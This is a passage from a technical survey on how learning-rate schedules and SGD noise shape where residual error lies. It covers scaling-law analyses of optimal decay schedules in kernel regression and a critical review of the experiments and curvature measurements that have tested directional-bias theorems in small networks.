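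Other results find little effect. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) studied networks of several linear layers with small initial weights. Under GD, these networks learn the components of their target in order of size. SGD learned them in the same order but took longer on each, and without label noise it reached the same solution. Their theory models SGD in the limit of small learning rates, so it does not cover the overshooting that produces the directional bias.

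In ordinary networks too, the effect of SGD noise depends on whether training reuses data. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) found no implicit-bias advantage from SGD noise in a variety of online settings, where every batch is new, unlike in training with repeated passes. When the researchers reduced the noise of a high-noise run to the level of a low-noise run, its loss curve quickly matched the low-noise run's, and the trained models computed similar functions. They conclude that small batches save computation in online training but do not produce better solutions.

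Even with repeated passes, full-batch training may be able to reproduce the benefit. Corlouer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Geiping and colleagues in which GD with an explicit penalty on large batch gradients matched the performance of SGD. The penalty replaced the noise in that case, but it too used the differences between batches.

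## Risk bounds for different schedules in one-pass kernel regression

The theorems on directional bias assume noiseless labels and compare algorithms at the same training loss. In practice, labels are often noisy, and the goal is low error on new data after a fixed number of steps. Recent work on kernel regression shows how this error depends on the whole schedule when SGD uses each example once, and which schedule minimizes it. The best schedules again start with a high learning rate and end with a low one, but the reason is closer to the textbook explanation of noise reduction.

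### A model with two exponents

In this one-pass setting, N steps with a batch size of 1 use N examples, and on average each step follows the gradient of the test loss. Each label is f*(x) plus noise of variance σ². The excess risk is half the mean squared difference between the model's prediction and f*(x) on new inputs. If h_j is the curvature of the population loss along eigenvector j and r_j is the residual, then

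excess risk = ½ Σ h_j r_j²

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, describe the problem with two exponents:

- The capacity exponent q, which is above 1, sets how fast the curvature falls: h_j = j^(−q).
- The source exponent s, which is above 0, sets where the target lies. At the start of training, eigenvector j contributes about j^(−(1+sq)) to the excess risk.

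A smaller s puts more of the target in flat directions and makes the task harder. With q = 2, the tenth eigenvector has a curvature of 0.01 and the hundredth 0.0001. The eigenvectors after the tenth account for about 0.4% of the initial risk if s = 1, but 24% if s = 0.25.

The intrinsic time t is the sum of the learning rates used so far. A thousand steps at 0.01 and a hundred steps at 0.1 both give t = 10. For small rates, the error along eigenvector j shrinks by a factor of exp(−h_j t), which depends on the schedule only through t. Without noise, the order of high and low rates would hardly matter, and the highest stable rate would be best.

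### How noise enters and fades

Label noise makes the order matter. In this model, the gradient noise along eigenvector j has a variance of about σ²h_j, so a step at rate η adds about η²σ²h_j to the mean squared residual along j. After a further intrinsic time u, a fraction exp(−2h_j u) of it remains. Weighting by curvature and summing over the eigenvectors gives the forgetting kernel:

K(u) = Σ h_j² exp(−2h_j u)

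The table shows the noise that remains in the risk from a single step when q = 2, in units of ½η²σ².

| | At once | After intrinsic time 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector 1 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| Eigenvector 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Eigenvector 100 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁹ |
| All eigenvectors | 1.08 | 0.0050 | 0.00016 | 0.0000050 |

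Almost all the new noise is in the steepest direction and decays quickly, but the little in flat directions takes longer to decay. As a result, the total noise falls only as a power of u, even though the decay along each eigenvector is exponential. By time u, noise has faded from the eigenvectors with curvature above about 1/u, those with j below u^(1/q). Summing j^(−2q) over the remaining eigenvectors gives u^(−(2−1/q)), so with q = 2 the total falls about 32-fold for every tenfold increase in u.

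The same argument applies to the part of the target that SGD has not yet learned. After intrinsic time t, it lies in the eigenvectors beyond t^(1/q), and their contributions to the risk add up to about t^(−s). Together, the two sums give the functional scaling law. If t_k is the intrinsic time at step k and T is the total,

excess risk ≈ T^(−s) + σ² Σ η_k² (1 + T − t_k)^(−(2−1/q))

Here ≈ means equal up to a constant factor, and T is at least 1. (A model restricted to the M steepest eigenvectors has a further error of about M^(−sq).)

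The derivation leaves out a feedback effect. Gradient noise also has a part proportional to the current risk, so noise from one step makes later gradients noisier. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that this changes the result by at most a constant factor if the learning rate stays below a small constant. Noise that passes through an intermediate step fades by the same power law as direct noise, so the indirect contributions total at most a constant multiple of the direct ones. Their proof treats SGD as a continuous process. In simulations of ordinary SGD with s = 0.5 and q = 4, averaged over 1,000 runs, the fitted law closely followed the loss under a cosine schedule, a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule and one that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate.

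### Constant, exponential and late decay

At a constant rate η, the noise term settles at about ησ², and the law becomes (ηN)^(−s) + ησ². With a higher rate, SGD learns the target faster but retains more noise. The best rate is about N^(−s/(s+1)), and the resulting risk is also of order N^(−s/(s+1)). The noise at a constant rate is mostly in steep directions. With q = 2, the top eigenvector accounts for 61% of the noise's contribution to the risk, and the first ten account for 94%.

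Exponential decay, which multiplies the rate by the same factor at every step, removes most of this noise but reduces the total intrinsic time. If the rate falls a millionfold over a million steps, the total is only about a fourteenth of what it would be if the rate stayed at its starting value. In the formulas, N becomes N/log N.

WSD holds the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it near the end. Li, Chen and colleagues study a version with no warmup and an exponential final phase. This version keeps most of the intrinsic time of a constant rate and removes most of the noise. In their analysis, it converges fastest of the three schedules, followed by exponential decay.

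### The schedule that minimises the law

*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best schedule without restricting its shape. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) used optimal control theory to reach the same answer in an equivalent model.

If the total intrinsic time T is fixed, so is the signal term T^(−s), and the only choice is how to spread T over the N steps. Let φ(u) be the learning rate when intrinsic time u remains. The noise term is σ²∫K(u)φ(u)du, and the number of steps is ∫du/φ(u), which must equal N. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of ∫Kφ and ∫1/φ is at least (∫√K)², with equality when φ(u) is proportional to 1/√K(u), or about u^(1−1/(2q)). The rate should therefore decrease as less time remains for noise to fade.

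To express this in steps, note that u falls by φ(u) at each step. It follows that u^(1/(2q)) falls in a straight line, and the learning rate at step k is proportional to

(1 − k/N)^(2q−1)

With this shape, the risk is about T^(−s) + σ²T^(1/q)/N. For constant σ, the two terms balance when T is about N^(q/(1+sq)), which requires an average learning rate of T/N. Whether SGD can use such a rate depends on s:

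- If s is above 1 − 1/q, the required rate falls as N grows. The best schedule decays from the first step, and the risk is about N^(−sq/(sq+1)).
- If s is below 1 − 1/q, the required rate grows with N and eventually exceeds the stability limit. The best schedule holds the highest stable rate and then decays with the same exponent, 2q − 1. The risk is about N^(−s), and the decay takes up a fraction of training that shrinks as N^(−(1−1/q−s)/(2−1/q)).

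The difficulty of the task thus determines when the decay starts, and the spectrum determines the shape of the decay. When s is exactly 1 − 1/q, the answer depends on constants that the scaling argument leaves out.

### Two tasks at a million steps

The table uses q = 2, which puts the dividing line at s = 0.5 and makes the decay exponent 3. It gives the risk after a million steps for an easy task and a hard one, with every unknown constant set to 1 and the peak learning rate tuned for each schedule.

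| Schedule | Easy task (s = 1) | Hard task (s = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0010 | 0.063 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0006 | 0.061 |
| WSD with exponential final phase | 0.0002 | 0.032 |
| Optimal | 0.0001 | 0.032 |

For the easy task, the optimal schedule has an intrinsic time of about 10,000 and starts at a learning rate of about 0.01. The rate falls to an eighth of its starting value halfway through training and to a thousandth after 90% of the steps. The best constant rate is 0.001, which gives an intrinsic time of 1,000. SGD therefore learns about 100 eigenvectors under the optimal schedule and about 32 at the best constant rate. If the rate were held at 0.01, SGD would also learn about 100, but the noise would leave a risk of about 0.01, a hundred times the risk under the optimal schedule.

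For the hard task, balancing the two terms would require an average learning rate of about 100, far above the stability limit. The formula for the decay fraction gives N^(−1/6), so the decay takes up roughly the last tenth of training, or 100,000 steps. In a run of a billion steps, it would take up the last 3%, or about 30 million steps.

On the hard task, the current loss can also be a misleading signal for when to lower the rate. At a constant rate of 1, again with unit constants, the noise contributes about 1 to the risk throughout. Between step 1,000 and step 900,000, the unlearned part of the target falls from 0.18 to 0.032, but the total risk falls only from 1.18 to 1.03. Someone watching the loss would see it level off early and might lower the rate hundreds of thousands of steps too soon. Li, Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations, where the loss under WSD fell more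 slowly than under a cosine schedule during the constant phase, then dropped sharply and ended lower.

### How much the shape matters

The optimum is broad. For the hard task, if the last fraction r of training follows the optimal decay, the risk with unit constants is about (N(1 − 0.75r))^(−1/4) + (rN)^(−1/2). (The 0.75 reflects the three-quarters of the intrinsic time that a decay with exponent 3 gives up.)

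| Fraction spent decaying | Unlearned target | Noise | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| 1% | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| 10% | 0.032 | 0.003 | 0.035 |
| 50% | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| 100% | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.046 |

Decaying from the first step raises the predicted risk by about 30% in this example, while all fractions from 10% to 50% give nearly the same risk. Since the law holds only up to a constant factor, it cannot by itself establish differences this small. Bordelon and Mori provide better evidence because they also minimised the exact recurrence for the average risk numerically. The best schedule stayed near its maximum and then fell rapidly for a hard task (s = 0.5, q = 5), but decayed throughout for an easy one (s = 1.25, q = 2).

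Li, Wang and colleagues show that many other schedule shapes reach the optimal convergence rate. If a schedule depends on the fraction of training completed and ends like (1 − k/N)^p, it reaches this rate whenever p > q − 1, with the peak learning rate tuned for each N. Linear decay, with p = 1, therefore suffices for q < 2, and cosine decay, which ends like p = 2, suffices for q < 3.

A slower final decay can leave too much noise from the last steps. On sufficiently easy tasks, p + 1 then replaces q in the risk exponent. For a constant rate, p is 0 and the exponent drops to s/(s+1). In simulations with s = 0.8 and q = 5, power decay with p = 4.2 followed the optimal exponent of 0.8, while cosine decay followed the predicted 0.71.

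### Schedules that ignore the length of training

All these schedules require knowing N in advance. A rate proportional to 1/√k does not, but its final value is about half its average, however long training lasts. Li, Wang and colleagues prove that no fixed, non-increasing schedule of this kind can guarantee a better exponent than the best constant rate, even if its overall scale depends on N. A better exponent would require the final rate to become so small relative to the average that the total intrinsic time stopped growing, and SGD could then not keep learning the target.

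This limit applies to the last iterate, the parameters after the final step. Averaging the parameters over many steps cancels much of the noise and avoids the limit. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair et al., 2026) combines averaging over a late stretch of training with a rate proportional to k^(−γ), where γ = 1 − q/(1+sq). For s between 1 − 1/q and 2 − 1/q, the resulting risk bound has the same exponent as the optimal schedule's, up to logarithmic factors. In the easy example above, γ is 1/3. For hard tasks, a constant rate with averaging achieves N^(−s). In the paper's experiments on language models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, averaging with a constant or 1/√k rate gave losses comparable to those of cosine schedules tuned separately for each training length.

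Increasing the batch size also reduces noise. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) shows that a constant learning rate with a suitable batch-size schedule achieves the same optimal convergence rates. In Bordelon and Mori's version, the batch grows towards the end while the learning rate stays at its maximum. For the easy task, SGD could process the million examples in about 10,000 steps and reach a risk of the same order.

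### Last-iterate bounds before 2026

Averaging gave the first optimal rates. *Harder, Better, Faster, Stronger Convergence Rates for Least-Squares Regression* (2016) shows that averaged SGD achieves optimal prediction rates for a range of kernel problems, recovering a 2015 result by Dieuleveut and Bach. But averaging over the whole run retains about 1/(hT) of the starting error along an eigenvector with curvature h, so the risk cannot fall faster than T^(−2). *Learning Curves of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Kernel Regression* (2025) proves a lower bound that helps explain why averaged SGD is not optimal when s is above 2.

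People usually keep the last iterate in practice, but its theory took longer to develop. Without label noise, the last iterate and the average converge at the same rate, according to *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime* (2021). With noise, the schedule matters. In *Last Iterate Risk Bounds of SGD with Decaying Stepsize*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021) studied a constant learning rate that is then halved at regular intervals. Their bound for linear regression does not depend on the number of parameters and is comparable to the one for averaged SGD, except for logarithmic factors. One of these factors reduces the effective number of steps from N to N/log₂N, for example from a million to about 50,000.

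Wu, Zou and colleagues also found that polynomial decay leaves at least as much noise as repeated halving, up to constants, at the same total intrinsic time. This is consistent with the 2026 results, which concern a different schedule with a similar name. The polynomial decay that Wu, Zou and colleagues studied divides the rate by a power of the number of steps since the decay began, so the rate falls quickly at first and slowly at the end. The optimal schedule in the 2026 results follows a power of the fraction of training remaining, so its relative decline is fastest at the end.

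Li, Wang and colleagues removed the logarithms. For ordinary SGD with discrete steps, they prove that the last iterate under a rate proportional to (1 − k/N)^p has an excess risk of at most a constant times

- N^(−sq/(sq+1)) if s is at least 1 − 1/q and p is above q − 1
- N^(−s) if s is below 1 − 1/q and p is above s/(1 − s)

For easy tasks this is minimax-optimal, meaning that no method using N examples has a better worst-case exponent. For hard tasks, N^(−s) is the best exponent for one-pass SGD with bounded learning rates, but other methods can do better. In the hard example, the minimax rate is N^(−1/3), which would give a risk of about 0.01 instead of 0.032. Bordelon and Mori cite earlier work that closes this gap by combining several passes through the data with averaging. Their own numerical results show that a momentum schedule improves on plain SGD for hard tasks.

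### Tests on neural networks

The theory assumes a linear model with fixed features, while a neural network's features change during training. Li, Wang and colleagues tested one qualitative prediction, that harder tasks favour a later decay, by training small networks to fit functions on a circle. They used a fixed peak learning rate and a linear final decay. The loss was lowest when the decay covered the last half of training for a jagged target and all of training for a smooth one.

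They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100. The best decay took up 40% of the steps after warmup when the task was to distinguish all 100 classes, and all of those steps when the task was only to separate animals from everything else. Changing the peak learning rate or the batch size sometimes changed the best fractions but not their order. The image results are averages over three runs. Each run lasted five epochs, so the results test the prediction outside the one-pass setting.

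The evidence on which regime applies to language models is mixed. Li, Chen and colleagues fitted a form of the law to one loss curve from each of two models, with 400 million and 1 billion parameters, and accurately predicted the curves under cosine and WSD schedules. They then used a fit to another 1-billion-parameter model to calculate its best schedule. The calculated schedule resembled WSD, with a final rate far below a tenth of the peak, and gave a lower loss than the three standard schedules they tried. The kernel theory associates this pattern with hard tasks.

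Bordelon and Mori found the opposite trend in a 125-million-parameter language model, where the best peak rate fell as training became longer, even with annealing. The theory predicts this for easy tasks. In an image classifier, the best peak rate under annealing stayed about constant, as the theory predicts for hard tasks. However, the theory does not cover Adam, the optimiser used for the language models, which rescales each parameter's step. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that something other than task difficulty, such as batch size, may determine the regime in practical pretraining.

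### How this differs from directional bias

In both theories, a high learning rate makes progress along flat directions but leaves error in steep ones, which a lower rate then removes. Bordelon and Mori point out that WSD can therefore be optimal on a plain quadratic loss, without the curved "river valley" landscape that others have used to explain it.

However, the error along steep directions comes from overshooting in the directional-bias theorems and from accumulated label noise in the power-law model, where the learning rate is always stable. Unlike in the theorems, the better schedule's advantage in the power-law model needs no mismatch between training and test loss, because SGD descends the population loss directly. The better schedule reaches a lower risk with the same number of examples.

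The final residuals differ as well. In the easy example, the unlearned part of the target lies beyond about the hundredth eigenvector. A calculation from the forgetting kernel shows that the optimal decay also shifts the remaining noise towards flatter directions. The first ten eigenvectors account for about a quarter of the noise's contribution to the risk, compared with 94% at a constant rate. In this model, the best schedule therefore removes so much error along the steep directions that most of what remains lies along flat ones, the opposite of the alignment with the top eigenvector in the directional-bias theorems.

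## Experiments built to test the theory

The theorems on directional bias predict where the remaining error lies and how it affects predictions on new data. Wu and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Beugnot and colleagues each tested their own results in experiments. In linear and kernel regression, they could compute the exact solution and therefore the true residual. For neural networks, Wu's and Luo's teams had to rely on test accuracy and an indirect measure of direction.

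### Simulations with a known solution

Wu and colleagues ran a linear simulation with 100 examples in 10,000 dimensions, starting training from zero. The moderate schedule ran SGD at a learning rate of 1.05, then at 0.1 for half as long. The small-rate schedule stayed at 0.2. The Rayleigh quotient reached its maximum under SGD with the moderate schedule and its minimum under GD and small-rate SGD.

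This result supports the claim about direction. But the data come from the distribution the theorem assumes, so the simulation cannot show whether real data behave the same way.

Luo and colleagues simulated kernel regression with ten training points and five test points. Each input has 100 random coordinates, scaled so that its squared length lies between 0.49 and 1. The label is the sum of the sines of the coordinates plus a little noise, and the kernel is (x·x′ + 0.01)². The annealed schedules use a high rate for 50 steps, then a tenth of that rate for the next 1,000. The high rate is 0.1 for SGD and 0.5 for GD.

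The researchers report that annealed SGD ended with a higher Rayleigh quotient and lower prediction error than GD, even though GD had lower training loss. They take this as support for their theorems. However, SGD's first-stage learning rate is far below the range specified in the theorem, so every step on an example shrinks that example's error smoothly.

The simpler explanation for SGD's higher quotient is that both algorithms fit the steep directions first, and SGD is at an earlier point on much the same path. The learning rates add up to 15 for annealed SGD and 75 for annealed GD, so GD trained about five times as far. If we ignore the overlaps between inputs, the error on an example of squared length 1 falls to about 21% of its starting size under SGD and 0.04% under GD. On an example of squared length 0.49, it falls to 91% under SGD and 63% under GD.

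The lower prediction error is also weak evidence, because this kernel can barely represent the target. Flipping the sign of an input reverses the true answer but leaves the kernel's prediction almost unchanged. Fitting the training labels therefore provides almost no information about new inputs and on average adds a little error. A less trained model can easily have a lower error, especially on five test points.

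### Test accuracy in two small networks

Both groups also trained networks on small parts of FashionMNIST, a dataset of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes.

Wu and colleagues used a five-layer convolutional network. They trained it on 2,000 images from the dataset's usual test set and tested it on the 60,000 images normally used for training. The moderate schedule used a learning rate of 0.01 for the first quarter of training and 0.001 for the rest, while the small-rate schedule used 0.001 throughout. SGD used batches of 25, and all runs included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

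Luo and colleagues trained a six-layer ResNet, a network in which some blocks of layers add their input to their output, on 1,500 images and tested it on 10,000. Their moderate schedule used a rate of 0.2 for 5,000 steps, then 0.02 for another 15,000. Their small-rate schedule used 0.02 throughout. SGD again used batches of 25. To reduce fluctuations, they averaged each run's last five accuracy measurements, taken 500 steps apart.

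The table gives mean test accuracies, calculated from the individual runs that the two papers list.

| Algorithm and schedule | Wu and colleagues (10 runs) | Luo and colleagues (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, moderate rate then lowered | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| SGD, small rate | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| GD, moderate rate then lowered | 81.5% | 81.4% |
| GD, small rate | 81.6% | 79.5% |

Annealed SGD had the highest mean in both studies. In Wu's experiment, it beat annealed GD in nine of ten runs (paired t-test, p = 0.0043), small-rate SGD in eight (p = 0.012) and small-rate GD in eight (p = 0.0095).

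Luo's team used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between paired runs by size and checks whether they favour one side. All three comparisons with annealed SGD gave a p-value of 9.54 × 10⁻⁷. This is 1/2²⁰, the probability that 20 fair coins all land heads, and the smallest p-value possible with 20 pairs. It means that annealed SGD won with all 20 seeds in each comparison, but it does not depend on the size of the wins, the narrowest of which was 0.13 percentage points.

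### Differences the theory does not predict

In the linear and kernel theorems, GD at either learning rate and SGD at a small learning rate all leave the residual along flat directions. If directional bias were the only cause of the differences in accuracy, these three runs should perform about equally well.

In Wu's experiment, the means nearly match, differing by at most 0.4 points. In Luo's, however, small-rate SGD beat small-rate GD by 2.3 points on average, and annealed GD beat small-rate GD by 1.9. Both also won with all 20 seeds, so the Wilcoxon test would give the same p-value of 9.54 × 10⁻⁷ for differences that the theory does not predict.

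The theory also implies that starting at a higher learning rate should help SGD more than GD. Wu's accuracies fit this prediction, but Luo's do not. In Luo's experiment, the higher starting rate added 1.3 points of accuracy for SGD and 1.9 for GD. In Wu's, it added 0.6 points for SGD and lowered GD's mean by 0.15, mostly because one GD run reached only 78.4%. Without that run and its counterparts, the gains are 0.7 points for SGD and 0.3 for GD.

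One reason may be that both studies compare runs after the same number of steps, while the theorems compare them at the same training loss. In each study, the learning rates in the moderate schedule sum to 3.25 times the total for the small-rate schedule, so the small-rate runs may simply have made less progress. That would explain why a higher initial rate also helped GD in the ResNet.

Unequal progress is less likely to explain why small-rate SGD beat small-rate GD, since both used the same learning rate. Batch normalisation may contribute. It rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the current batch, which are noisier for 25 images than for 1,500. Luo's ResNet uses batch normalisation. In Wu's network, which does not, the gap between SGD and GD at the small rate was only 0.2 points. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the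 cause.

Both groups also varied the learning rate, to check that GD had not lost only because of a poorly chosen rate. Luo's group tried eight initial rates from 0.001 to 1. SGD did best at 0.2 and GD at 0.5, but GD's best result was still below SGD's. Wu's group tried six rates between 0.001 and 0.16, and both methods did best at 0.01, where SGD again beat GD.

Wu's sweep also shows how much the network differs from the linear model. In the linear model, with nearly perpendicular inputs, 2,000 examples and batches of 25, GD should tolerate learning rates about 80 times as high as SGD can. In the network, SGD stopped converging at rates around 0.08 and GD at around 0.16, only roughly twice as high. The 80-fold figure assumes fixed curvature, which a network does not have. Still, the result gives little reason to assume that these images are nearly perpendicular, as the theorem requires.

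Neither group measured whether its "moderate" rate made SGD overshoot on the steepest examples while GD remained stable. The accuracy results support the practical claim that SGD with a fairly high initial rate generalises better on these small tasks, but they are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism.

### The relative Rayleigh quotient

To test the mechanism in a network, one would need the direction from the current parameters to the solution. A network's loss has many minima, and its Hessian changes from point to point. Wu and colleagues therefore used the gradient g in place of the residual and divided by the largest curvature at the same point:

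relative Rayleigh quotient = gᵀHg / (gᵀg × largest absolute eigenvalue of H)

A value near 1 means the gradient lies along the steepest direction. In their convolutional network, annealed SGD had a higher value than GD or small-rate SGD. Luo and colleagues used the same measure on the ResNet and also found a higher value for annealed SGD than for GD at either rate.

The flaw is that the gradient already gives extra weight to steep directions. On a quadratic loss, the gradient is Hr, so each component of the residual r is multiplied by its curvature. Suppose the Hessian has eigenvalues 20 and 1, and the residual is 1 along the steep direction and 10 along the flat one. About 99% of the squared residual lies along the flat direction, and the residual's Rayleigh quotient is 1.19, or 6% of the maximum. But the gradient is 20 along the steep direction and 10 along the flat one, so its relative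 Rayleigh quotient is 0.81.

For a quadratic loss, the gradient's quotient is never lower than the residual's. A low value for the gradient is therefore good evidence that the residual lies along flat directions, but a high value does not establish the residual's direction. The measurements for GD and small-rate SGD are thus more informative than the high value for annealed SGD, even though the theory depends most on the annealed result.

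Comparing values between runs does not fully solve the problem. A run with a higher gradient quotient also has a higher residual quotient when there are two directions and a fixed Hessian, but the order can change with many directions or when the runs end with different Hessians. Wu's team also estimated the largest eigenvalue with only five rounds of the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian. Any error from stopping early makes that estimate too low and the relative quotient too high.

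Noise can concentrate the gradient in steep directions without any change in the learning rate. In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed SGD on a quadratic loss with persistent gradient noise and measured the share of the squared gradient that lies in the steep directions. At a constant learning rate and from a large enough starting error, this share first falls and later stabilises. In their simulations with 500 dimensions, 50 of them steep, the stable share approached 1 as the gap between steep and flat curvatures grew.

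Their formula shows that the gradient can be misleading about where the error lies. Suppose 50 directions have curvature 100, the other 450 have curvature 1, the noise is equally strong in every direction and the learning rate is small. Once the error has settled, the steep directions contain about 92% of the squared gradient but only 0.1% of the squared residual. The relative Rayleigh quotient would be about 0.92, even though almost all the error lies along flat directions.

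This mechanism alone does not explain why annealed SGD had a higher value than small-rate SGD in Wu's network, because both schedules ended at the same rate. But it shows that a high value can occur without the directional bias in the theorems. Gradients also often lie along high-curvature directions in ordinary training. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that during SGD the gradient soon lies mostly in the space spanned by the top few Hessian eigenvectors, roughly one per class in the dataset.

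### Kernel classification of handwritten digits

Beugnot and colleagues avoided the proxy by using a kernel model, whose exact solution they could compute. They took 1,000 training images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and converted them into feature vectors with a convolutional kernel network. A Gaussian kernel with scale 30 reached 98.5% test accuracy without regularisation, and regularisation improved this by only 0.04 points. They used plain GD at a constant learning rate for all training.

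In the first experiment, every run stopped at the same training loss, but the learning rate varied between runs. As the rate approached the stability threshold, the part of the residual along the top eigenvector grew, the RKHS norm of the error fell and test accuracy rose. The useful range of learning rates was narrow, as the theory predicts. Since every run ended at the same training loss, faster or slower progress cannot explain the result. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that the direction of the error can affect classification accuracy.

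The second experiment varied the training loss at which GD stopped. The high rate was better when training stopped early, but its advantage disappeared as the loss fell and both rates approached the accuracy of the exact solution. This agrees with the theorem's condition that the remaining training loss must be large compared with the test error of the exact solution.

The third experiment changed the scale of the Gaussian kernel. A larger scale increases the condition number, so the theory predicts a greater benefit from a high learning rate. The gap in accuracy between the two rates grew with the scale, as predicted. Scale 30, used in the other experiments, gave the best test accuracy, so the effect was not limited to a badly chosen kernel.

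The high rate in the second experiment was 0.99999 times the stability threshold. Beugnot's team chose it using the test accuracies in the first experiment, because rates inside the window from their theorem made GD converge too slowly. Even at this rate, GD needs about 35,000 steps to halve the error along the top eigenvector. Their low rate was half the threshold, and at that rate a single step removes that error entirely.

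The chosen rate can still produce a useful bias without meeting the theorem's conditions. At 0.99999 times the threshold, the top direction decays more slowly than any direction whose curvature is between 0.001% and 99.999% of the largest. Only directions flatter than this range decay more slowly. The residual can therefore lie mostly in steep directions for a long time, even if the flattest direction would eventually dominate. Beugnot's team attribute the mismatch to their conservative proof and suggest a better analysis would allow the residual to lie in a group of top directions.

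The experiments also averaged results over ten random starting points. Kernel regression usually starts from zero, and a random start can add error along flat directions, which low-rate GD is slow to remove. This may have made the high rate look more useful than it would be in ordinary kernel regression. The experiments did not use SGD or annealing, so they support the link between direction and accuracy but do not test whether a typical SGD schedule creates the right direction.

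### Newer evidence and larger models

Neither FashionMNIST experiment appears to have an independent replication. Recent work has instead measured related quantities, some of which bear on the theory's assumptions.

One of these assumptions is that leaving error along the top training direction raises the test loss relatively little. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) measured curvature while adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to new image datasets. At one checkpoint on a dataset of pet breeds, the full training loss had a curvature of 21,842 along its top eigenvector, while the test loss had a curvature of only 14 in the same direction. A small error there would raise the test loss about 1,500 times less than the training loss.

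On another dataset, the two curvatures were nearly equal, at 18,634 and 18,230. The mismatch that makes annealing useful in the theory can therefore be very large in one task and almost absent in another. The study measured curvature only at single checkpoints, and it compared SGD with Adam rather than comparing learning-rate schedules.

The choice of optimiser also affects whether the results apply to current models. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) found that SGD's updates align with the top Hessian eigenvectors more strongly than Adam's, whose alignment stayed around 0.05. Developers usually train large language models with Adam or similar methods and use much of the text only once, whereas Luo's experiment used plain SGD and went through the same 1,500 images about 333 times. Such experiments can show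 that an effect is possible in a small network, but not whether it occurs, or how large it is, in models trained at today's scale.

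## Measurements of steep and flat directions in neural networks

The FashionMNIST tests compared accuracies and used the gradient as a stand-in for the residual. Other researchers have measured curvature, step lengths and gradient directions throughout training. Their results support parts of the theory, but also show that the curvature of a network's loss changes with the learning rate, which the theorems do not account for.

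### Flat minima and steep residuals

Many researchers believe that SGD tends to approach flat minima, solutions around which the loss curves little overall. This is compatible with directional bias, which leaves the residual along steep directions, because directional bias concerns the direction from which training approaches a solution, not which solution it approaches.

In a single run, a high learning rate can select the flatter minimum and leave most of the remaining error along that minimum's steeper direction. Suppose a loss has two minima, A with curvatures of 50 and 1 and B with curvatures of 20 and 1. GD at a rate of 0.097 cannot settle at A, where the stability threshold is 0.04, but it can settle at B, where the threshold is 0.1. It approaches B along the steep axis because 0.097 is above 2/21, the rate at which the errors along both axes shrink equally fast. If the two errors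 start out equal, the steep one is about seven times as large as the other after 50 steps.

In linear and kernel regression, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so no solution is flatter than another and only the directional bias can occur. In networks, both flatness and direction depend on how the parameters are scaled. For example, the model w₁w₂x fits the single training example x = 1, y = 1 at both (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). These solutions give the same function, but the largest curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second. The steepest direction also changes from the diagonal to almost exactly the w₂ axis.

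In *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) try to measure sharpness in a way that doesn't depend on how the layers are scaled. They take the trace of the Hessian multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the predicted probabilities. In theory, rescaling the layers doesn't change this trace, but their experiments use a diagonal approximation, for which this is only roughly true.

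They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SGD at four learning rates, one run each.

| Learning rate | MNIST sharpness | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10 sharpness | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73,102 | 96.8% | 1,176,416 | 71.7% |
| 0.01 | 7,629 | 98.1% | 386,314 | 80.7% |
| 0.05 | 168 | 98.5% | 148,640 | 74.8% |
| 0.1 | 3,668 | 97.7% | 95,287 | 60.9% |

On MNIST, lower sharpness mostly went with higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 cut sharpness to a quarter and accuracy by 20 points. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to unstable training at the highest rate. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that low sharpness is informative only in runs that have converged. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 32 on CIFAR-10 also lowered both measures, cutting sharpness to a third and accuracy by three points,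 over three runs at each size.

Even the MNIST pattern is hard to interpret, because the curvature of a cross-entropy loss can fall just because the network grows more confident. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* exactly solves a two-class example in which the Hessian late in training is proportional to 1/(ηt), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. At the same step, a run with a higher learning rate has lower curvature because it has progressed further. In one MNIST run by Ahmed and colleagues, sharpness fell from 4,307 to 190 between epochs 10 and 20, while accuracy rose by only 0.1 points. Their batch-size experiments also give little reason to prefer the new measure, since on MNIST it was always close to 500 times the ordinary Hessian trace. The formal link to generalisation gives no reason to prefer it either, because their printed bound falls as sharpness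 rises, the opposite of what they claim in the text.

### Steps that cross the steepest direction

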